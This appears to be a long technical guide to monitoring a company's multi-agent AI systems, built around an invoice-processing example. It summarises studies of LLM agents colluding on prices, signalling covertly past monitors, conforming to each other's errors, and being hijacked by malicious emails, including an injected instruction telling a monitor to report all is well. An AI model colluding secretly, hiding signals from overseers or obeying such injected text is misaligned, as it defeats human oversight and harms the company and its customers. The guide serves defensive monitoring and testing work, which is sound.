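Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This suggests shared blind spots, though how strongly depends on how many wrong answers each question offered. For a company whose agents only approve or reject invoices, the useful figure is how often two agents err on the same invoice. The company can estimate this by testing all three agents on invoices for which it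 already knows the right decision.

Agents can also talk each other into a mistake. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and this can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer because other agents disagree. Reid and colleagues cite tests that found considerable conformity in a range of leading models. They recommend that agents answer before they see each other's answers, that the company vary the models and prompts, and that one agent argue against the majority. Using models from different vendors only partly solves the problem, since agents from several vendors believed in the AI Village's nonexistent list.

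If each agent logs its answer before and after the discussion, conformity will show in its own baseline as the rate at which it gives way to the others. A shared blind spot won't show there. Comparing the agents with one another doesn't reliably expose it either, because agents that all make the same mistake still agree. To detect it, the company needs an outside check, such as phoning the supplier or having a person review a random sample of approvals.

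### Prices that rise without an agreement

The invoice company buys packaging from suppliers that may let agents set their prices. These agents could keep prices high through what economists call tacit collusion, in which each agent avoids cutting its price because it predicts that the others would match the cut. The company would then pay more even though the agents never exchanged a message.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models can collude. Two agents sold competing products in a simulated market. The researchers told each agent only to maximise its firm's long-term profit, and did not mention cooperation or say that its rival was a program. Each agent saw both firms' past prices but not the demand formula. Prices quickly settled well above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of the instructions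 pushed them higher. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that this also holds with GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause by pausing a simulation, replacing an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, and then resuming the simulation. Prices were substantially higher than without the change, so this kind of reasoning seems to be part of the explanation.

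Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a similar market with four sellers. The figures show why high prices are hard to sustain:

| Situation | Price | Profit per seller per round |
|---|---|---|
| All four compete | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| All four charge what a monopoly would | 2.05 | 0.20 |
| One seller cuts its price and three do not | 1.50 for the one | 0.34 for the one, 0.08 for the others |

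Every seller would gain by undercutting the rest for a round. Yet markets of four Claude agents earned 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition, while four Gemini agents earned 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents earned 24 per cent. GPT agents earned none of it, but buyers did not benefit, because the agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Lee used each vendor's cheapest model with reasoning turned down as far as possible, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models.

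It would be convenient if buying agents from different vendors prevented the problem. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and uniform markets, although the market with one agent from each vendor did collude less than the average uniform one. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more hopeful. They ran agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

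| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two similar, patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and data weakened the coordination, but a difference in model size did not. Having more sellers eventually weakened it too, but Lee's results with four Claude or Gemini agents show that four sellers are not always enough.

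The software around the agents can also affect their behaviour. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every round using a full history that included their rivals' prices. Agents that only occasionally chose a price range, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority that inspected only the model and the prompt would miss part of the cause of high prices.

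All four studies are simulations. The best evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software, not language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not announce when they adopt it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors. Adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, but only at stations with local competitors.

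Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where every station had adopted the software than where none had. Assad and colleagues found no increase in these areas when only some stations adopted it. This is an interaction harm in a real market, because one station's software did not raise margins until its neighbours had software too. The study cannot show whether the stations used the same product, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved.

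A separate baseline could have registered this harm, because each station's margin rose above its own past level. That is less likely with new agents. Lee notes that language models can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds, so a reference period that began a little later would record the high price as normal. Even when a baseline shows a rise, it may flag the wrong agent. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, but DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and earned more from it. The seller also owns the baseline and has little reason to treat a rise in profit as a fault, while the buyer, who does have a reason, lacks access to the records.

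### What better features can catch

The case for separate baselines is stronger than these examples suggest, because several of them use poorly chosen features. "Prepared a large transfer" leaves out most of what Payments did. The company could add one feature to Payments' baseline, the time since the supplier's bank details last changed. If edits and transfers are unrelated, about 10 per cent of large transfers fall in the same hour as an edit, and even fewer go to the supplier whose details were edited. Under the fraud, all 24 large transfers go to a supplier whose details changed in the same hour. Payments' baseline would then show the fraud clearly without anyone reading Intake's log.

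The dishonest supplier who split a 12,000-euro bill into three invoices is just as easy to catch with a feature that tracks the total paid to each supplier per week. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be working alone, but each sent the others a large number of messages and files, nearly 60 on average.

Interaction harms also often start with one agent. Reid and colleagues say that many of the failures they examine are a single agent's failure spreading or growing, so making individual agents more reliable reduces failures further along. Barrak's result is consistent with this, because if the first step is the best predictor of failure, monitoring the first agent closely is more useful than adding another check on the last one.

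Features about other agents add false alarms and maintenance work. A company with 200 agents has 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible pairs of sender and receiver. One feature for each pair would produce about 107 false alarms a day at the usual three-deviation limits. Most pairs never interact, so the company can monitor only those that do, but it still has to keep the list of those pairs up to date. Somebody also has to think of the right feature before the harm occurs, and the owner of Payments may not know that Intake's edits are worth watching.

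### What no single agent's record can show

Payments' baseline could show the fraud because Payments could see in the supplier record when the account had changed. A pattern that involves two agents can appear in one agent's record only if that record includes some information about the other agent.

When an attacker combines information disclosed by several agents, often no agent departs from its own baseline. For example, one agent might look up customers' names 100 times a day and another might look up customers' purchases 100 times a day, usually for different customers. An attacker with an ordinary staff account could replace some of the usual questions with ones that ask both agents about the same people. Each agent would still receive 100 ordinary questions a day, and neither would see the other's answers. Any feature computed from one agent's log, including its inputs, could have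 the same distribution as before. The only difference would be that both agents were asked about the same customers, and detecting that requires both logs.

The other harms can be sorted by the same test:

| Harm | What one agent's record can show | When it shows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Edits timed to precede transfers | Payments to recently changed accounts | Payments does not receive the date of the change |
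| A bill split into small invoices | A high weekly total for one supplier | The supplier bills under several names |
| Combined disclosure | An unusual question or questioner | Every question is ordinary |
| An error passed along | A missing field, or a sum unusual for the supplier | The wrong value is plausible |
| Agents persuading each other | Frequent changes of answer after a discussion | Nobody logs the first answer |
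| A shared blind spot | Nothing | Always, unless somebody checks the answers against outside facts |
| Price coordination | Margins above their earlier level | Prices were already high when records began |

Separate baselines cannot, even in principle, detect combined disclosure through ordinary questions. They cannot detect a shared blind spot either, though monitoring the agents together would not reveal it to the extent that they simply agree. Separate baselines miss most of the remaining harms only when the features are poor or the history starts too late. A plausible error is a borderline case. Intake's log contains both the email with the word "kronor" and the record without it, so checking the content could reveal the mistake, but counting Intake's actions would not.

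It is unclear how much a joint detector would add in practice. Patil and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tried defences with and without shared histories on the same scenarios, but they measured which replies the agents blocked, not which harms a monitor would notice afterwards. A fair test would run joint and individual detectors on the same logs. It would also give the individual detectors features for peers, message volume and data received, because almost any joint detector would look good against baselines that count only transfers and emails.

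## Monitoring the group as well as each agent

Group-level monitoring examines totals, pairs, sequences or whole networks of agents. It works alongside a separate baseline for each agent, because a single agent behaving very strangely is still easiest to spot in its own record. The table lists the methods in order, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

| Method | What the monitor needs | What it can catch |
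|---|---|---|
| Group totals and limits | Counts from each agent | Small changes in many agents, sums split into parts |
| Baselines for pairs | The joined logs of two agents | Events that coincide more often than usual |
| Rules over sequences | The order of steps across agents | Known frauds that involve several agents |
| Models of the whole network | Every message, usually with its text | Unfamiliar patterns, errors that spread |

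### Group totals and limits

A group limit caps the combined total of several actions, whichever agents take them. Suppose a supplier splits a 12,000-euro bill into three equal invoices under different company names, which gets past a weekly limit for each supplier. If all three names use one bank account, the paying company can limit what each account receives. With a limit of 10,000 euros a week, the enforcement point would hold the third transfer until a person had checked it, but 8,000 euros would already have been paid. A supplier with three bank accounts would get past this limit too.

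Totals can also reveal a change that is too small to notice in any one agent. Suppose a company runs 16 payments agents, one for each subsidiary, and one day each agent is exactly one standard deviation above its average. None reaches the usual limit of three. The company can add up the 16 deviations and compare the sum with its normal spread. If the agents vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of √16 = 4:

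```
16 / 4 = 4 standard deviations above average
```

This is well outside the limit. Random rises and falls partly cancel out across 16 agents, while a shift in one direction adds up.

Real payments agents rarely vary independently, because they share month-ends and perhaps a language model. Suppose the correlation between any two of them is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. The sum then varies much more on ordinary days:

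```
Variance of the sum = 16 + (16 × 15 × 0.2) = 64
16 / √64 = 2 standard deviations above average
```

The same change now raises no alarm. Adding more agents hardly helps, as the table shows for agents that each rise by one standard deviation:

| Correlation | 16 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | None |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

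A company that wrongly assumed independence would set its limit at 12 instead of 24 and get a false alarm on about 13 per cent of ordinary days. It is safer to measure the spread of the total directly during the reference period.

The company can recover some of the lost sensitivity by adjusting for the shared cause. If the number of invoices due explains all of the correlation, the company can compare each agent's transfers with the number expected for that day's workload. If the workload was ordinary on the day all 16 agents rose, the total would then be about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected number. This adjustment fails when the fraud itself adds to the workload, for example through false invoices.

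Totals can hide a single bad agent, as in the earlier example of ten Payments instances, so each agent still needs its own limit. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about evidence that arrives over time. The monitor should use the highest score if signs of misconduct are rare but strong, and add the scores up if the signs are weak but constant. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case. Two of their tests assume for simplicity that scores are independent, which they acknowledge is generally untrue.

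Both methods can miss a small group of agents. If four of the 16 independent agents each rise by 2.9 deviations, no agent reaches three, and the total is also only 2.9 deviations above its average. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) uses a scan statistic to look for such groups. The statistic compares the average score of each possible group with the average of the other agents, adjusts for group size, and keeps the largest difference. Sixteen agents form 65,534 possible groups, but the software can sort the agents by score and test only the top one, the top two and so on, which takes 15 comparisons. Some group will always look somewhat odd by chance, so the company has to set the limit from scans of past normal days.

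### Baselines for pairs of agents

A pair baseline records how often the activities of two agents normally coincide. In the earlier example of a fraudster who timed Intake's edits, an edit and a large transfer fell in the same hour 24 times in 240 hours. If the events were unrelated, the expected count would be 2.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so 24 is about 14 standard deviations above the expected count. In practice, the company should take the normal count from its own history.

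Pair baselines can also reveal an attacker who combines facts from two agents. Suppose each agent looks up 100 of the company's 5,000 customers a day. If their lookups are unrelated, about 100 × 100 / 5,000 = 2 customers a day will appear in both logs. An attacker who asks both agents about the same 20 customers raises that overlap above 20. But an attacker who asks about only one customer raises the overlap from two to about three, which nobody would notice.

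The main problem with monitoring pairs of agents is the number of pairs. Fifty agents make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so at three-deviation limits each feature produces about 1,225 × 0.0027 = 3.3 false alarms a day. Monitoring one feature of each agent individually at the same limits would produce about one a week. The company could reduce false alarms from the pairs to that rate by widening their limits to about 3.9 deviations, but it would then miss weaker signs of fraud.

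Watching only the pairs that interact reduces the number of baselines and false alarms. If each agent works with three others, only 75 pairs need a baseline, and each feature gives a false alarm about once every five days. Pairs that should never interact don't need a baseline, because any message between them justifies an alarm. OpenAI meant the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work in isolation, so a monitor could have raised an alarm at any message between them, provided that it covered the package repository they used to communicate.

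### Rules over sequences that cross agents

If the company already knows which combination of actions it fears, it can write a rule against it, such as "no payment within a day of a change of bank details". This rule would have stopped the fraudulent transfer of 4,800 euros, which Payments prepared three minutes after Intake changed the supplier's account. Such a rule works from the first day because it needs no reference period.

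The rule delays honest suppliers who change banks, and a fraudster who knows about it can wait 25 hours. Both problems are smaller if the payment is held until the phone check described earlier is complete, rather than for a fixed time. A similar rule can protect the single customer whom a pair baseline would miss. Once someone has asked one agent about a customer's purchases, the enforcement point can stop that person from asking another agent about the same customer's insurance claims.

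Such rules depend on knowing which actions belong together. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and others in which researchers split an attack across several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies were connected. Trace identifiers provide much of this information, but they do not link separate tasks, so the payment rule should take the date of the change from the supplier record.

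Somebody also has to think of each dangerous sequence in advance. If the company instead flagged every sequence it had never seen, most of the alarms would be false, because agents often find new ways to do ordinary work.

### Models of the whole network

An interaction graph is a record of which agents exchanged messages and which tools they used. It differs from the permissions graph in the section on shared resources, which showed what information could travel where. Three research systems look for problems in interaction graphs. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) matches activity against known attacks. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) tracks errors as they spread through a discussion, and *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for agents whose responses differ from the rest.

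| | SentinelAgent | GUARDIAN | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point is | An agent or a tool | An agent at one step of a discussion | An agent |
| Each line is | A message or a tool call | A message carried into the next step | A channel for messages |
| Suspicious activity is | A known attack path, or a step that a model judges unsafe | A response or link that the software cannot reconstruct well | A response unlike those of the other agents |
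| The system learns from | A list of attack paths, which experts correct | The discussion itself | Normal discussions |

SentinelAgent starts with a graph of all the interactions that the system's design allows. A language model proposes normal paths and attack paths for that design, and security experts correct them. While the agents work, SentinelAgent builds a second graph of what they do. If it finds a suspicious path, it checks each step on it again with a stricter threshold. If every step still looks normal, it passes the case to a person.

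He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on an email assistant in which a classifier sorts incoming messages and a responder answers some of them. In one attack, a malicious email makes the responder send false information in the user's name. The attack follows the same path as an ordinary automatic reply, from the inbox through the classifier and responder to the outgoing mail, so SentinelAgent has to examine the content of the messages and the recipient's address as well as the path.

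It detected this attack and another in which the responder asked for private calendar details. In a second case study, on Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One, it detected malicious code hidden in a request for a summary. The evaluation describes only individual attacks, which the researchers created themselves, and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

GUARDIAN converts each agent's response into a list of numbers. It compresses the responses and the links between agents, then tries to rebuild the originals. Common patterns are easier to rebuild than rare ones, so a large error suggests something unusual. For example, an attacker might change the year 2016 to 2015 in one agent's answer, and other agents might repeat the mistake. GUARDIAN removes the most suspicious agent before the next round. Because it keeps training during the discussion, an attacker who makes gradual changes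 may be able to shift what it treats as normal, although it excludes anomalies it has already found from training.

BlindGuard describes each agent by its own response, the average response of the agents it hears from, and the average of the whole system. It trains only on normal discussions and creates artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some of the responses. An agent's score then depends on how similar its description is to everyone's:

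```
Anomaly score = −(average similarity to all agents, including itself)
```

BlindGuard cuts off agents with high scores, so it may cut off the wrong agent when most of the group is mistaken. Suppose four of five agents repeat the same false claim and have a similarity of 1 to one another, while the fifth, which is honest, disagrees and has a similarity of 0 to the others. The four each score −0.8 and the honest agent scores −0.2, so the honest agent looks the most suspicious.

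Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on four network structures and three kinds of attack: prompt injection, false memories and tool misuse. They call its performance competitive and say it copes better with varied attacks than detectors trained on labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues claim state-of-the-art accuracy for GUARDIAN. A good ranking against other methods does not show how many false alarms a company should expect when attacks are rare. Both systems also suit agents that discuss the same question, whereas Payments and Intake in the invoice system do different jobs and would write differently even on a normal day.

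### Detecting secret collusion

In secret collusion, agents work together towards an outcome that their operator has not approved, and hide that they are doing so. They may conceal signals in ordinary sentences, so a monitor that reads only the conversation can miss them. Rose and colleagues therefore used a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) to estimate whether the agent is colluding. They then combined the probe's scores for all the agents in a group.

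In the paper's benchmark, NARCBench, the probe trains on committees of four agents that choose between two options. In the collusive runs, two of the agents first agree in a private channel to push the worse option. With all four language models tested, the ranking score (the chance that the probe rates a collusive run as more suspicious than an honest one) reached 1.00 on committees in subject areas the probe had not trained on.

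Rose and colleagues then used the probe, without further training, on a game of blackjack in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through innocent-sounding table talk. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the conversations and a few examples of collusion, caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs.

Results were weaker on six other kinds of misconduct, such as approving sabotaged code or promoting a stock dishonestly. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best method caught 38 per cent of collusive runs. This result is imprecise because the set has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.8 per cent.

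All these agents had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested pairs that had no such instructions but sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it properly. The best of five methods scored 0.73 and three did no better than chance. The agents put the collusion into words only twice in the 229 rounds that the researchers counted as collusive. Some of those rounds may have involved bad judgement rather than collusion.

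### Errors that inflated the results

Mohsin and Rahman argue that the near-perfect scores mostly show that a probe can detect an instruction to collude. They built a benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Some of its agents receive the instruction but refuse, which separates having the instruction from acting on it. Other agents coordinate in private for honest reasons.

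One error was to score a discussion after the vote. By definition, successful colluders have voted for the option they were pushing, so the data already contains the answer. A rule that flagged any discussion with a vote for that option, without using a model, reached a ranking score of 0.99 after the vote but found nothing before it. Language models that read the conversations scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. NARCBench's main committee test also scored runs after the vote.

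Another error was that agents with the instruction were compared only with agents without it. NARCBench's method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (its ranking score was 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from that of normal agents. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

They then trained a stronger probe on examples that included refusers and honest coordinators. The table compares it with other monitors on 1,000 attempts at collusion, successful or not. Each monitor had to classify each discussion before the vote and could wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of the other discussions.

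| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| NARCBench's probe | 7% |
| Best language model reading the conversation | 25% |
| Stronger probe | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% |

The 86 per cent is misleading. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model received, the stronger probe's score for ranking colluders above refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with two other models and with code reviews, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some signal remained, but most of the original signal had come from the instruction.

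The advantage over text monitors was also misleading. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a reader with a record of which option each agent had publicly supported in each round, and it still caught only 5 per cent of attempts. The text monitors did badly mainly because the public conversation contained little evidence.

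Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents the instruction and telling them they could choose whether to follow it. 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused. A probe trained on their choices could still separate colluders from refusers after the instruction was removed, with a ranking score of 0.73. But even the best version of the probe caught only 45 per cent of attempts, and more training examples did not help.

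Probes can also respond to a goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into some agents' models, then gave every agent the same honest prompt. The stronger probe separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but at its original alarm threshold it also flagged 21 to 28 per cent of honest runs, so a company would have to set a new threshold before using it. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have responded to the style of the training examples instead of the goal.

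The critique also has limits. One person wrote all the scenarios, the agents used fairly small open models, and no agent had learned to collude by itself. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on runs in which agents colluded without instructions. A simple word classifier scored 0.89 on those runs because the agents colluded openly. In a similar setting, Rose and colleagues found only two spoken cases in 229, though the two teams used different runs.

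A detector of instructions can still alert the company to an attack. But the company shouldn't treat an alarm as proof that Intake misbehaved, because Intake may have read a hidden instruction in an email and refused it. Probes also require access to every agent's internal state, which a company that rents its model usually does not have.

The same checks apply to simpler monitors. A company that tests a fraud detector on old logs should end each log before the supplier's complaint. The test should include failed frauds and honest activity that resembles fraud, such as a week with many new suppliers.

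### A central monitor is also a shared resource

Every group method brings data from several agents into one place, which adds to the privacy risks of full logs. In the permissions graph, the monitor connects agents that the company had tried to keep apart. He and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent and give it privileged access to the agents' records. If that assumption is wrong, an attacker gains more from the monitor than from any of the agents it monitors.

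A monitor built on a language model is also vulnerable to instructions in the text it checks. The email meant to hijack Intake reaches the monitor too, and could contain an instruction to report that all is well. If the monitor can stop agents, an attacker may try to halt the company's payments by making an honest agent look suspicious.

The simpler methods expose less data. A group total needs only counts, and the rule about bank details needs only an account number and two times. The monitor can count customers who appear in two logs without receiving their names if the logging software replaces each name with the same code in both logs. Network models usually need the full text of messages, which is a good reason to start with totals and rules and to send full messages to a monitor only for high-risk tasks.

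The company should give the monitor an identifier, a policy and an audit trail, like any other agent. Ideally, the monitor can read the records it needs and raise an alarm, but cannot send email, change logs or edit policies. Ordinary software can calculate the totals and pair counts, so a language model has less to read.

### Agents that belong to other organisations

A company's monitor covers only its own systems. If a fraudster's agent sends the same altered invoice to 20 companies, each company sees one change of bank details and one payment, while the bank that receives the money sees 20 payments into one new account. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They also identify gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but do not recommend policies for closing them.

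Shared incident reporting would help with some of these cases. The first company to discover the fraud could report the account number and the agent's identifier, if it has one, to a common register. The other 19 could then check the register before they pay. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason for identifiers that many services can recognise.

Reports arrive only after somebody has noticed a loss, so the register cannot protect the first victim. A mistaken or malicious report could also cut off an honest supplier. The register would have to record who made each report and give the accused supplier a way to correct it. Companies may hesitate to report if doing so would reveal their customers or their own mistakes.

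Market-level monitoring would track the interactions between agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents from different organisations trade in controlled markets, separate from the open internet and the financial system. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check their actions before these affected the real world. The four layers of protection would be market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

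The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, are mainly concerned that a network of limited agents could together match a person at any task. They suggest tracking which tasks groups can solve that no member could solve alone, and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also look for small groups in the interaction graph that exchange a lot of information and stay together over time.

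The operator of such a market would have every seller's prices, so it could also look for the price coordination that a buyer cannot see. But it would hold confidential data from competing companies, which makes the privacy problem of a central monitor much larger. Tomašev and colleagues say that centralised oversight of very large systems may not be possible. They expect the four layers to work well together only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Those failures may be correlated if the agents and the software that monitors them use the same language model.

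## Testing the separation and containing a single agent

An assessor can check whether agents are really separate by trying to make them cross the boundaries between them. This is safest in a test copy of the system, with invented suppliers and a dummy bank. Before starting, the assessor should write down what counts as a pass.

### Five tests with pass criteria

| Test | What the assessor does in the invoice system | Pass criterion |
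|---|---|---|
| Borrowed identity | Sends requests from Intake that claim to come from payments:02, first using only the name and then a copied token | The enforcement point refuses every request, and the log names Intake as the sender |
| Another agent's action | Uses Intake's credentials to request an approval, which only Matching may give | The enforcement point refuses, and Matching can still approve invoices |
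| Marked record | Saves an invented bank balance in Payments' private notes, then questions the other agents | The balance appears nowhere outside Payments, and Payments can still retrieve it |
| Policy change | Replays 500 requests before and after lowering Payments' limit from 5,000 to 4,000 euros | Decisions change only for Payments' transfers above 4,000 euros |
| Reconstruction | Gives a reviewer the logs of 20 finished tasks | The reviewer explains at least 18 correctly, misses no handover and takes at most 15 minutes per task |

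The numbers in the last row are examples, and the company should base its own on how quickly it would need answers during a real fraud. If the logs needed to judge a test are missing, the result is undecided under Zhao's rules for checking claims, so it doesn't count as a pass.

A copied token may well get through unless the company has tied each token to its rightful agent's key.

The assessor should send the approval request directly with Intake's credentials. If the assessor only asks Intake to approve an invoice and Intake declines, the refusal shows how the model behaved but not whether the policy works. The assessor has to check the tool calls as well as the reply, because Red Hat describes agents that decline a request after already calling a tool they never declared. Violations were most common when the request resembled the agent's real job, so asking Intake to "confirm" an invoice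 is a better test than asking it to book a flight.

A marked record can leak without appearing in any final answer. *AgentLeak* (2026) measures leaks separately for each channel, including internal channels between agents. In the invoice system, the assessor should search messages, saved memories and tool calls for the exact balance and for rounded or reworded versions of it. Reid and colleagues recommend testing conversations as long as the real tasks, because models get worse at withholding information as a conversation gets longer.

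The result also depends on which boundary the assessor tests. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports no leaks between separate fleets of agents in 80 attempts. But in another test, a search by meaning returned entries it should have withheld in 43.9 per cent of 164 attempts. The same search failed to return permitted entries in 14.3 per cent of 28 attempts.

For the policy test, the assessor must restore the database before the second replay so that both runs use the same facts. Orchestrator may still assign a payment of 4,500 euros, which Payments can no longer make. The task now fails, but the decision about Orchestrator's own request has not changed. If any of Matching's decisions change, Matching and Payments probably share a rule or a policy file.

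The reviewer in the reconstruction test should be someone who did not build the system. Reid and colleagues suggest also asking the reviewer how confident they are and where somebody could have intervened. A confident wrong answer is more worrying than an admitted gap, because it suggests the logs are misleading.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose an agent leaks in a share *p* of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* trials is:

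```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

With a leak rate of 1 per cent, 300 trials would all be clean only 4.9 per cent of the time. A run of 300 clean trials therefore puts the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials with no leak | Leak rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate just below 1 per cent could still mean nearly 100 leaks in 10,000 tasks. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so a new model, tool or kind of question needs new trials. It is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker will look for a question that works instead of picking one at random.

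A new question can reveal a leak that repeating an old one would miss. Suppose 5 per cent of possible questions always cause a leak and the rest never do. If the assessor picks 30 questions at random and asks each ten times, there is a 21 per cent chance that all 300 trials will be clean. With 300 different questions, that chance is practically zero. Similarly, an enforcement point returns the same decision for the same request every time, so its tests should cover many kinds of request.

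If the assessor finds a leak and the company repairs it, the assessor needs new questions for the next round, because the company may have fixed only the cases already tested.

### Testing the assembled system

Four agents can each pass their own tests and still, working together, pay 4,000 euros for an invoice of 4,000 kronor. Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together in the configuration the company will use, over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. They also recommend injecting faults, or deliberately breaking something to see whether the system contains the error, recovers from it or makes it worse.

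| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Intake's record loses its currency | Matching holds the invoice until somebody supplies the currency |
| Orchestrator assigns the same payment twice | The company pays once |
| The transfer service replies five minutes late | Payments checks whether the transfer exists before trying again |
| Matching stops responding | Invoices wait, and Payments pays none of them |

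The company can start testing with Intake, Matching and ten invented invoices. It can then add the other agents, several copies of Payments and longer runs, and finally use real invoices while a person approves every transfer. A language model's output varies between runs, so the company should run each case many times with and without the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages, model calls and tool calls. The tool saves matching records of normal and faulty runs, but users have to compare them themselves.

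The largest test of this kind so far seems to be that of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, and interfered with messages between agents by losing, delaying or corrupting them. A fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 per cent of those runs failed. The arrangement of the agents made a large difference:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed despite a fault |
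|---|---|
| Flat | 53.0% |
| Sequential | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | 3.2% |

The flat arrangement did better mainly because later agents could often get the missing evidence by another route. In a set of matched cases, switching to it rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed tasks, while changing the language model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. These figures don't show how often a working system fails, because the researchers deliberately caused the faults. But the agents in the invoice system work almost in sequence, so the company should take the result seriously. Payments can read the invoice record directly instead of relying on Orchestrator's message. This won't help if Intake wrote the wrong sum in the record, because the record and the message would then contain the same error.

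About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2 per cent for messages that arrived with part of their content missing. A test should therefore compare the final payment with the original invoice rather than rely on the absence of error messages.

The assessor also has to be careful about assigning blame. If a test gives Matching a false purchase order total and it approves the invoice, the result shows that the error spread, but not that Matching ignored evidence against it. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of 1,191 runs with injected faults, argues that the second claim can be made only if valid contrary evidence was visible before the agent first used the false fact.

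People who approve transfers are part of the system too. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known bad cases into their queue and comparing how many they catch under a normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time.

### When Payments' risk score crosses its limit

The company can slow Payments down, require a person to approve its transfers, revoke its credentials or stop it. Each response also affects the other three agents.

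| Response | Orchestrator | Matching | Intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Payments from 40 transfers a day to 10 | Its queue grows by 30 invoices a day | Its approvals get older before anyone acts on them | It answers more emails about late payments |
| Require approval for each transfer | It must wait without giving the invoice to another copy | It works normally unless the approver falls behind | It has to tell suppliers that payments are pending |
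| Revoke credentials | It receives refusals and may keep retrying | It approves invoices that Payments cannot pay | It gets complaints as invoices fall due |
| Stop Payments | It gets no replies and may wait indefinitely | It approves invoices that Payments cannot pay | It gets complaints as invoices fall due |

Slowing Payments limits the damage but does not prevent it. Ten transfers a day at 5,000 euros each could still cost the company 50,000 euros a day. Having Ms Mendes approve each transfer protects the money better, but at three minutes per transfer it would take her about two hours a day. Stopping the agent can destroy evidence in its working memory, so the company should save the memory first.

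Most alarms are false, so requiring approval is usually a sensible first response to a high score. The company can revoke credentials at once for more serious events, such as an attempt to use another agent's identifier. If the other copies of the agent look normal, the company should restrict only the one that triggered the alarm, because the rest can then take over its invoices with little effect on the other three agents. If the cause is a shared memory or a model update, restricting one copy won't be enough. The company should also note the restriction in the monitoring records, since the extra emails and retries it causes may raise the other agents' risk scores.

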